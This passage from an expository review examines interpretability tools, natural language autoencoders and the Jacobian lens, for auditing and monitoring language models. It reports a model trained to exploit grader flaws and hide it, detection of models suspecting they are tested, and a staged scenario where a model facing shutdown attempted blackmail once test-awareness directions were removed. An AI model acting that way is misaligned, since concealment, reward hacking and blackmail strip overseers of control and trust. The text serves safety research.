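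- The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long.
- The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its final vector into an estimate of the original activation.

Write $V$ for the verbalizer and $R$ for the reconstructor. Training reduces the average squared distance between each activation $h$ and its reconstruction,

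$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)} \left[ \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2 \right],$$

where $z$ is the description. The reconstruction score compares this error with the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}.$$

For example, if guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's average error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

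Training has two stages. The first, called the warm start, gives the verbalizer something sensible to write:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each.
2. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the summaries. This usually gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

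The second stage no longer uses Claude's summaries. It repeats these steps:

1. The verbalizer writes descriptions of a new batch of activations.
2. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to bring its estimates closer to the originals.
3. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement to prefer descriptions that led to good reconstructions, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier style.

The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The loss does not require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became gibberish while the score went up.

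### Editing the description

Editing the descriptions provides the strongest evidence that they are related to the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it. The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of that line.

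The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the results, $\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)$. They then added this direction to the model's own activation at the line break:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert},$$

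where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a strong enough push, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually ended on "mouse" or "house". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly half, and some of the lines were odd.

The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the push may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized, and the resulting push produced more odd answers than a random push did. The edit contained no odd number for the model to copy. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and sampling, and the researchers couldn't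 reproduce it on the public version.

Both experiments are weaker than the interchange interventions described earlier, because they add a direction to the activation instead of replacing its content, and a direction can steer a model without recording anything. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation at the line break with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6's rhyme didn't change. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

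Šekrst and Geld also think the reward experiment supports less than its developers conclude. The push carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers lose points. In that case, the experiment shows that a state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs.

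### What the descriptions found in audits

The audits are better evidence of practical value. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in its original language. Those examples confirmed the suspicion independently of the autoencoder.

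In another audit, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the mismatch. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method, which traces how features influence one another, supported this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a game with a known solution, in which an AI auditor had to find a model's hidden motive. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed flaws in the model that graded its answers and to hide that it was doing so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with access to descriptions succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors without descriptions.

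This success may not come entirely from the activations, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model and its weights already held knowledge of the motive. This matters to anyone who wants a record of what one activation held, though not to an auditor who only wants to find the motive. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide some evidence against the worry. They subtracted a model's original activations from those of a version trained to conceal a word. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models they tested, and further training on such differences helped with models the autoencoder had not seen.

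The hardest audit to assess concerns whether a model suspects it is being tested. Descriptions indicated this suspicion in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations. Suspicion appeared in the descriptions more often when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a "this is a test" direction, and generally less often when they made the test prompts more realistic.

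Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they point out that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would respond the same way. These checks therefore don't show that the state is a belief about being tested.

### False claims about the input

People can check many of the descriptions' claims against the text the model was reading, and many of those claims are false. A description of the carrot couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. When a passage discussed Korean historical records, a description named a chronicle the passage didn't mention. Errors like these are often close to the subject but wrong in detail.

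Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that claims from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 autoencoder were plausible 64% of the time when they concerned a theme, 28% for a named entity and 24% for a detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstruction score rose.

Zhang and Turner tested how true an autoencoder's descriptions must be to score well on reconstruction. They trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and one with a warm start on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude then checked the claims in their descriptions against the text.

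| Warm start | Score after warm start | Final score | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended with almost the same reconstruction score, though one produced about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary autoencoder less accurate. Both were small and trained on little data, and even the better one made far more false claims than Anthropic's autoencoder. But Anthropic's had a lower reconstruction score, 0.61.

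A few true words may be enough for a good reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when asked to make everything else up, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last token still scored 0.67.

False words can also help reconstruction. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a 2026 forum post, describes an autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. About 90% of the specific claims in its descriptions had no support in the input. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations in the descriptions with others of the same kind lowered the reconstruction score by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. A wrong name can still help the reconstructor if the verbalizer tends to produce that name for a certain kind of text.

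Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that changing one specific claim at a time in descriptions from a released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test often misses content that is present. Although this seems to be the opposite of the forum post's result, the two are compatible, since many small effects can add up when someone changes every name at once. The score gives little protection against a false claim in either case, because the reconstruction hardly depends on the claim in Dingeto's test, and in the forum post's test it depends on details that are mostly wrong.

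### Why a high score can't establish truth

Suppose an autoencoder's verbalizer accurately describes the reward experiment by writing "even numbers are rewarded". Now suppose we change the verbalizer to swap the words "rewarded" and "penalized" in everything it writes, and change the reconstructor to swap them back before reconstructing the state. The reconstructions and the score stay exactly the same, but a person reading the description would now wrongly conclude that even numbers are penalized.

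Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this for any consistent relabelling. Let $\sigma$ be a rule that turns each possible description into another, never giving two descriptions the same replacement, so that an inverse rule $\sigma^{-1}$ can undo it. The new verbalizer applies $\sigma$ to what the old one would have written, and the new reconstructor applies $\sigma^{-1}$ before reading. Their combined effect is

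$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ (\sigma^{-1} \circ \sigma) \circ V = R \circ V.$$

Any score that depends only on the round trip from activation to text and back must therefore be the same for both pairs, even though a person can learn completely different things from the text. So no reconstruction score, however high, guarantees that the words have their normal meanings.

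The proof doesn't show that real autoencoders use such codes, or that scores and accuracy are unrelated in practice. The warm start and the style penalty both favour ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that on several tests with known answers, descriptions became more informative as the score increased, though sometimes only slightly. In one classification test, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

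They looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so a code based on exact wording or word order is unlikely. But a pair that consistently reversed the meanings of reward and penalty could pass this test, because the reversed meaning would survive translation.

Dingeto did find private codes in small models trained on artificial stories, where the content of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. A reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer still used the true claims but relied much less on the false wording, so the code was specific to the pair that had trained together.

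### Telling a true account from a close rival

Denamganaï argues for measuring directly what someone could learn from a description. The test starts with a real conversation between a user and a model. Another language model writes a short, true account of it, then up to eight false versions that change one or two claims, such as "trademark" to "copyright". A judge has to pick out the true account using some evidence, which may be the conversation itself or only a description of one activation from near its end.

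Some false versions look suspicious even without evidence, so Denamganaï repeats the test with evidence from the wrong conversation. Let $A$ be the average share of false accounts that rank below the true one, with ties counting as half, and $F$ the same share with the wrong evidence. The gain from the evidence is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - F}{1 - F}.$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, a judge given the autoencoder's descriptions scored $A = 0.615$, compared with $F = 0.563$ when given descriptions from other conversations. The gain is (0.615 − 0.563)/(1 − 0.563), or about 12% of the gap between $F$ and 1.

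| Evidence (Qwen2.5-7B, 96 conversations) | Ranking when rivals describe other conversations | Gain against close rivals | Gain after rewording the true account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.970 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Description of one activation | 0.857 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Linear probe on the activation | 0.857 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The second column, where guessing scores 0.5, shows that the description is usually enough to tell which conversation the activation came from. It is much less useful for telling which of several similar accounts of that conversation is true. On Gemma-3-12B, descriptions gave a gain of about 26%, compared with at most 7% for the logit lens. An activation oracle for Gemma gave 19%, but Denamganaï asked it only to describe the text, which it was not trained to do.

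Some of this failure may come from the activations rather than the verbalizer. A probe trained to recover the general content of the conversation also did badly against close rivals, and Dingeto concluded that many specific facts are largely missing from the activations of the same Qwen model. One vector near the end of a long conversation may not encode whether a question was about trademark or copyright. An overseer who can read the conversation doesn't need the description for such facts anyway.

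### A hint that the descriptions leave out

Descriptions would be more valuable where the conversation doesn't settle the question. Denamganaï's second test is whether a description can show that a hint caused a model's single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question. Suppose the model chooses B without a hint, but switches to D when the prompt mentions that a Stanford professor favours D. In a control prompt, the professor favours B, which the model would have chosen anyway. Both transcripts contain a hint naming a letter, followed by that letter, so they can be told apart only by running the model without a hint.

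A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could partly distinguish the two cases. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint; they described the question and its topic. Judges using the descriptions never gained more than 8%, and the other two text readers did no better.

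Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while control hints usually pointed to the right one. A judge that knew the answers could therefore often tell the two apart by checking whether the hint was correct. To control for this, Denamganaï also scored the Qwen probe on questions from one set that the model got wrong without a hint, where every hint pointed to a wrong option. The probe still reached 0.84.

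The probe may have detected a conflict between the hint and the model's preference, which is not quite the same as a record of what caused the answer. Denamganaï also read the descriptions at only one position, chosen because the probe worked best there. Even so, the activation held information that bore on the cause of the answer, and the descriptions left it out. This is unsurprising, because the training objective rewards a description for reproducing large differences between activations, and a fact that is important to an overseer may account for little of the difference. An autoencoder with a score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained.

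### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld think the problem is more basic than errors and omissions. They imagine a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then explains that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part, which identifies the state, and not the explanation of what the state does. If the explanation instead claimed that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

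Explanatory words can affect the reconstruction, as the change from reward to penalty did. Šekrst and Geld reply that such words improve the score when they point to the right region of activation space, whether or not they describe the state's role correctly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested which claims matter for reconstruction by deleting them one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones, though both trends were noisy. All these claims were about the input, so the test provides no evidence about claims concerning the model's reasoning. Šekrst and Geld add that we should expect this order if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text rather than whether it is true.

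The developers don't treat the score as proof either. They recommend reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions, and confirming anything important by another method. In their results, claims about themes and claims that recurred were more likely to be true. They also argue that an unprompted remark is better evidence than an answer to a leading question. Asking an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian suggests an answer, whereas the autoencoder's mention of Russian was unprompted.

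Used this way, a description suggests where to look. Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that descriptions are hardest to confirm in the cases that matter most. Researchers can search training data for mistranslated examples, but they can't look up whether a model believes it is being tested or has a hidden goal.

They do propose a check that needs no such record. A researcher changes an explanatory claim and sees whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, the researcher adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation, as in the rhyming experiment, and tests whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld want developers to report explanatory claims separately from identifying ones, and to mark them as hypotheses until they pass such a test. Passing would still be weaker evidence than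 a successful interchange intervention.

### Making the claims checkable

The forum post tries to fix the autoencoder's reward. During training, a program counts how many of the names and numbers in a description appear in the input, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward when more of them do. After 800 further steps, the share that appeared rose from 12.4% to 41.7%, with the reconstruction score almost unchanged at about 0.42. This is encouraging for one model, but the program looks only for exact matches with the input, so it can't check whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true.

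Dingeto tried rewarding a verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up because the verbalizer restructured its sentences, while a separate check found no improvement in the claims. Dingeto therefore changed the model under study. The method, called RECAP, chooses some content in advance and trains small linear predictors to find it in the model's activations. The model trains along with them, to reduce

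$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + w\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}},$$

where the first term is its usual error in predicting text, the second is the predictors' error, and $w$ sets the balance. This pushes the model to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear probe can read. A new probe, trained separately, can then check what the verbalizer writes about it.

In Pythia-160M, a small language model, Dingeto chose the presence of particular words as the content. New verbalizers then made true claims about that content 44% to 46% of the time, but almost never did so for the untreated model. A probe for telling true claims from false ones scored 0.96 with RECAP and 0.82 without it, where 0.5 is chance. When Dingeto edited false descriptions to get the best possible reconstruction score, the probe still scored 0.95, while a probe on the untreated model fell to 0.51.

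RECAP can protect only content that developers thought to specify, and the presence of a word is much simpler than a motive or a plan. RECAP also makes content decodable without ensuring that the model uses it.

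## The Jacobian lens: reading what a state disposes the model to say

A reconstruction score measures how well a description identifies an activation, regardless of how the model uses that activation. The Jacobian lens instead interprets a state by its effect on the model's output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) count a word as present in a state if the state would make the model more likely to say that word, now or later, on average over many contexts.

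This criterion is partly causal because it depends on how the state affects the output, but the effect is averaged over other contexts. A state can therefore contain "spider" in a sentence where the model never writes the word, and it can contain a word that doesn't affect the answer to the current prompt.

### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose someone makes a small change $\delta$ to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The final-layer vector at the same position or a later one, $t'$, then changes by approximately

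$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\, \delta.$$

The matrix of derivatives in front of $\delta$ is the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues compute it on 1,000 ordinary text sequences of 128 tokens each, then average over sequences and positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual rescaling and unembedding matrix:

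$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving out $J_\ell$ gives the logit lens.

The averaging matters because the Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it uses the concept in that prompt. Suppose an activation has a direction for 7. Strengthening it makes "14" more likely on 2 × (3 + 4), "35" more likely on 5 × (3 + 4), and "7" more likely on 3 + 4 alone. Say each effect has size 1, half of all contexts involve only the sum, and the other half involve the sum multiplied by one of ten numbers, equally often. The average effect is 0.5 on "7" and only 0.05 on each product, so the lens reads the direction as 7.

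The Jacobian lens isn't trained on labelled reasoning steps, so it can't learn to add 3 and 4 itself, as a probe can. It also differs from the tuned lens, an older method that learns to predict the model's final output from an intermediate activation. On a prompt with the unspoken step "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the model, while the Jacobian lens found "Mars" first. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains why in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. A learned predictor picks up whatever the model is likely to work out later. The Jacobian lens instead measures the effect of a tiny change to the activation, which leaves little room for further processing, so the result more closely reflects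 what the activation contains now.

Each word has a direction at each layer, given by a row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more words than dimensions, so weighted sums of these directions could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be written as a sum of a few word directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. An activation's J-space component is the nearest vector in this set. These components never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

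### Reading and swapping an unspoken step

Claude Opus 4.5 answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 correctly without writing any steps. Gurnee and colleagues saw 21 reach the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the model, 42 about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 only in the final layers. The values could therefore be decoded in the order the calculation requires. Separate experiments that copied activations between runs showed that the values affected the answer at the same depths.

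To test state-side sensitivity, the researchers exchange two words in an activation. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions for the two words, $V^{+}$ its pseudoinverse, and $\sigma$ the operation that exchanges two numbers. The new activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h.$$

Here $c$ holds the amount of each word in the activation. The formula exchanges those amounts and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

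For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens found "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal state changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, the swap made the predicted new answer rank first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

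Swapping the animals started to work earlier than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the direction for "ant" worked only because it contained some "6", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth. Nanda finds this persuasive and replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. But on some prompts there, the two swaps were about equally effective, so the direction for the intermediate concept may contain some of the answer in those cases.

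Another experiment meets both the input-side and the state-side conditions. The model was given a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. It had to reply with one letter, either repeating the last choice or switching. The lens found words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, although both prompts named both strategies. Swapping these words in the model's internal state reversed its choice in both directions.

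Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the lens had found the part of the activation that affects the answer. For 90 two-step prompts, they built a direction for each unspoken step without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the step in different ways. They then split each direction into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component held roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it alone produced the predicted answer on 61% of prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers held the J-space amounts for the original step fixed. They conclude that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the new step into the J-space. However, holding those amounts fixed also keeps the original step in place, which may have counteracted an effect the remainder had by another route.

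Swaps are much less reliable for some kinds of content. In a test of 192 swaps, the same swap had to work across several questions about one thing, such as a country's capital, language and continent. Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases for countries and in none of 48 for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the lens has the wrong directions for them. So even if the lens shows a 7 while the model computes 2 × (3 + 4), a swap along that direction may not work.

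### How much the Jacobian adds

*Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports an objection by Erik Hoel, who writes the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, that the simpler logit lens already captures much of this structure. Gurnee and colleagues say the same. They compared the two lenses on six sets of prompts with known unspoken steps. The Jacobian lens found more of the steps on every set, but its lead was modest on two sets, including the two-step factual prompts. Its advantage was clearer when they intervened on the model. On the two-step prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the unspoken step disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's direction.

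*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked (2026)* tested both lenses on Minerva-7B to find prompts on which the model suppresses something it represents internally. In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens found 25 such prompts and the logit lens found 21. Interventions along the Jacobian lens's directions produced 11 corrections, while three kinds of control direction produced none.

Nanda points out that a version of the lens that counts only effects on the current token does just slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests. Most of the measured gain comes from including words the model might say later.

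### Removing the strongest words

To test causal necessity, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't just stop it from saying its answer. When they used the widest band, accuracy on two-step prompts fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

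Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. But its summaries, translations and sonnets scored well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its scores on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, also fell below Haiku's, so the damage extended beyond multi-step reasoning.

On GSM8K's word problems, the removal hurt the model's performance much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Writing down an intermediate result seems to reduce the need to hold it in the J-space.

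These results show that a group of directions is necessary, but not that any particular step is. Because the damage was selective, the removal probably didn't just disrupt the model in general. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the experiment as deleting the J-space "entirely", but the experiment removed ten directions, fewer than the 25 or so that are typically active.

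A narrower removal targeted the model's suspicion that it was being tested. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and related words, such as "simulation". The model then wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

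The model's good behaviour therefore depended partly on these directions, though it still declined to blackmail in most runs. Šekrst and Geld's objection to the autoencoder's evidence of such suspicion also applies here, because the directions may represent only how artificial the emails look.

### A word that only some tasks use

The lens can find the same word in two tasks even when only one of them depends on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 different tasks on eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. The lens found the language's name about equally easily in every task. They then replaced that name with another language's in the model's internal state, across the tokens of the question. The table shows the results for a Spanish passage.

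| Task | Normal answer | Answer after exchanging "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway (a French sentence is present) | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" meets the criteria of decodable content and state-side sensitivity when the model names the language or an author, but only the first criterion when the model continues the passage. Anthropic compares the word in the second case to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The model must still represent the language somewhere to write Spanish, but in a form that this swap doesn't change.

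A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text with a fixed line width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but the lens showed almost no numbers. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties left the line breaks unchanged. When the model was asked how long a line was, the lens did show the count, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

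### What the lens can miss

The lens has directions only for single tokens. "Blackmail" takes more than one token, so it appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative, the template lens, by averaging activations from passages that lead up to a chosen word. It worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, and swapping its Tchaikovsky direction for its Beethoven direction changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But it needs a list of words in advance, and like the tuned lens it sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate steps. Nanda adds that many models split numbers into digits, so a step like "twenty-two" may have a direction in the model but none in the lens.

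In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. The model may not yet have formed anything it could put into words, or the average effect on the final layer may be a poor guide in layers this far from the output. In Minerva's early layers, the Jacobian lens identified six prompts that the logit lens missed, and missed four that the logit lens identified, which looks more like noise than an advantage for either.

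Averaging can hide content as well. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens's response to a direction $v$ of length 1 is the product of three quantities:

$$\lVert J_\ell v \rVert = a(v)\, \rho_\tau(v)\, \rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer, $\rho_\tau$ is how consistent the effect is across later positions, and $\rho_c$ is how consistent it is across contexts. Both $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ range from 0 to 1. None of the three depends on how much of the activation's variance the direction explains, so the J-space's small share of the variance is no reason to dismiss it.

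Ostrow and colleagues tested the formula on a prediction task in which the token before a clue indicates whether the clue has its normal meaning or the opposite. If the two meanings are equally common, the clue's effects cancel and $\rho_c$ is zero, even for an ideal predictor that uses the clue every time. In small transformers trained on the task, the effects canceled much less completely, but the lens still ranked the clues by consistency, as predicted. A reasoning step whose effect depends heavily on context could therefore rank low even if it is important.

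A Jacobian also describes only small changes, and an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. Fitting the lens on more text doesn't remove this problem. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind (2026)* found that lenses fitted on 100 and 1,000 prompts gave very similar patterns across the layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, which shows that the estimate is stable but not that it is accurate. Nanda expects the errors to matter more for interventions than for reading, because strengthening an imprecise direction also strengthens its error. Nanda also expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses in audits.

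In one of Anthropic's own audits, the lens may have missed something. An AI investigator applied it at one layer to the English message that Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. The investigator did not find Russian-specific words as early as the autoencoder's descriptions had mentioned Russian, and concluded that the model had not yet represented the user as Russian. The benchmark counted this as an error, but its answer key came from the autoencoder study, so the test can't rule out that the autoencoder was wrong.

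Gurnee and colleagues worked with ordinary models, and *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens (2026)* extends the method to looped ones. The paper argues that a failure to carry a state forward to the output can reveal something about the architecture, because the lens is computed from the model's own derivatives rather than trained on its outputs.

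## Which criterion oversight needs

An overseer who wants to catch a model misbehaving may not need a faithful record of its reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trace this claim to a 2025 paper on written reasoning, in which Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued that the key property for monitoring a running model is monitorability. Monitorability is how well a given monitor, using given evidence, detects a given behaviour on new cases.

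A second paper from the same group, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), gives a practical reason. Nobody can interpret a model's computation well enough to measure faithfulness directly, but researchers can test a monitor on cases whose answers they know. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues agree that most practical purposes don't require faithfulness. They also stress that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a monitor that can't read French can't check a model that reasons faithfully in French.

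Part of the case for monitoring written reasoning doesn't apply to latent reasoning. On a hard enough task, a model has to write out its steps to succeed, so a plan to do harm should appear in the text. A latent reasoning model may need its latent states just as much, but nobody can read them without a probe or similar tool. Researchers then have to show that the tool detects such plans.

### Detecting reliance on a hint

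Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested this in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* by asking models each question twice, once with an added hint, a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave the suggested answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The monitor had to detect this reliance using only the run with the hint.

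The hinted answer was always correct. A model rarely reaches a particular wrong answer without a hint, so if the hints had been wrong, a monitor could have succeeded just by checking whether the model's answer matched the hint.

The researchers compared four versions of Llama 3.2 1B. One answered directly, one wrote out its steps, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, used latent reasoning. SIM-CoT also trains a decoder to turn each latent state into a written step. Some models ignored hints or did worse with them, so the researchers trained all four to follow hints.

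A probe on the activations at the answer was the most consistent monitor across tasks and types of reasoning. On maths problems, monitors that read the written steps could match it, because relying on the hint often left a visible contradiction. The final answer differed from the last calculated result in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and in 4% of the others. On commonsense questions, where a model can write plausible support for almost any option, contradictions appeared in only 26% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and in 7% of the others.

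Text decoded from the latent states had similar limits. On maths, a monitor reading the logit lens's output from the latent models did about as well as a similar monitor reading written steps. SIM-CoT's decoder didn't help, and on the commonsense questions it produced the same uninformative phrase about "people" for every state.

The table shows how well the answer probe worked on datasets it was not trained on. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The change from the original dataset is in brackets.

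| Model | New maths problems | New questions about social situations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.90 (−0.01) | 0.88 (−0.06) |
| Written steps | 0.91 (0.00) | 0.76 (−0.05) |
| CODI | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.74 (−0.17) |
| SIM-CoT | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.53 (−0.25) |

On the social questions, simply checking whether SIM-CoT's answer matched the hint scored 0.63, so the probe was worse than no probe at all.

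The probe also worked on the model that answers directly, which has no latent states or written steps, so its success is not evidence that it reads a record of reasoning. It may not detect the hint's influence either. Because the hints were correct, a model that relied on one would have got the question wrong without it, so a monitor could do well by recognising questions that are hard for the model. A monitor given only the question and the direct answer scored 0.87 on the new maths problems, close to the probe's 0.90.

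### When detection and faithfulness come apart

Li and colleagues present two case studies. In the first, DeepSeek-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning, looked for security flaws in code. The researchers then fed its explanations back to it and trained probes to predict whether an explanation contained a given step, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, but a classifier trained on the words alone did about as well, so the probes may only have detected what the model was reading.

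An intervention gave better evidence. Removing the variation along the direction the probe used to identify a vulnerability changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, and in 23 of the 59 cases the researchers couldn't extract a verdict from both outputs.

A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the explanations as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. It matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case it accepted a claim that null characters inside a string would make the program write past the end of its memory, although the functions involved all stop at the first null character.

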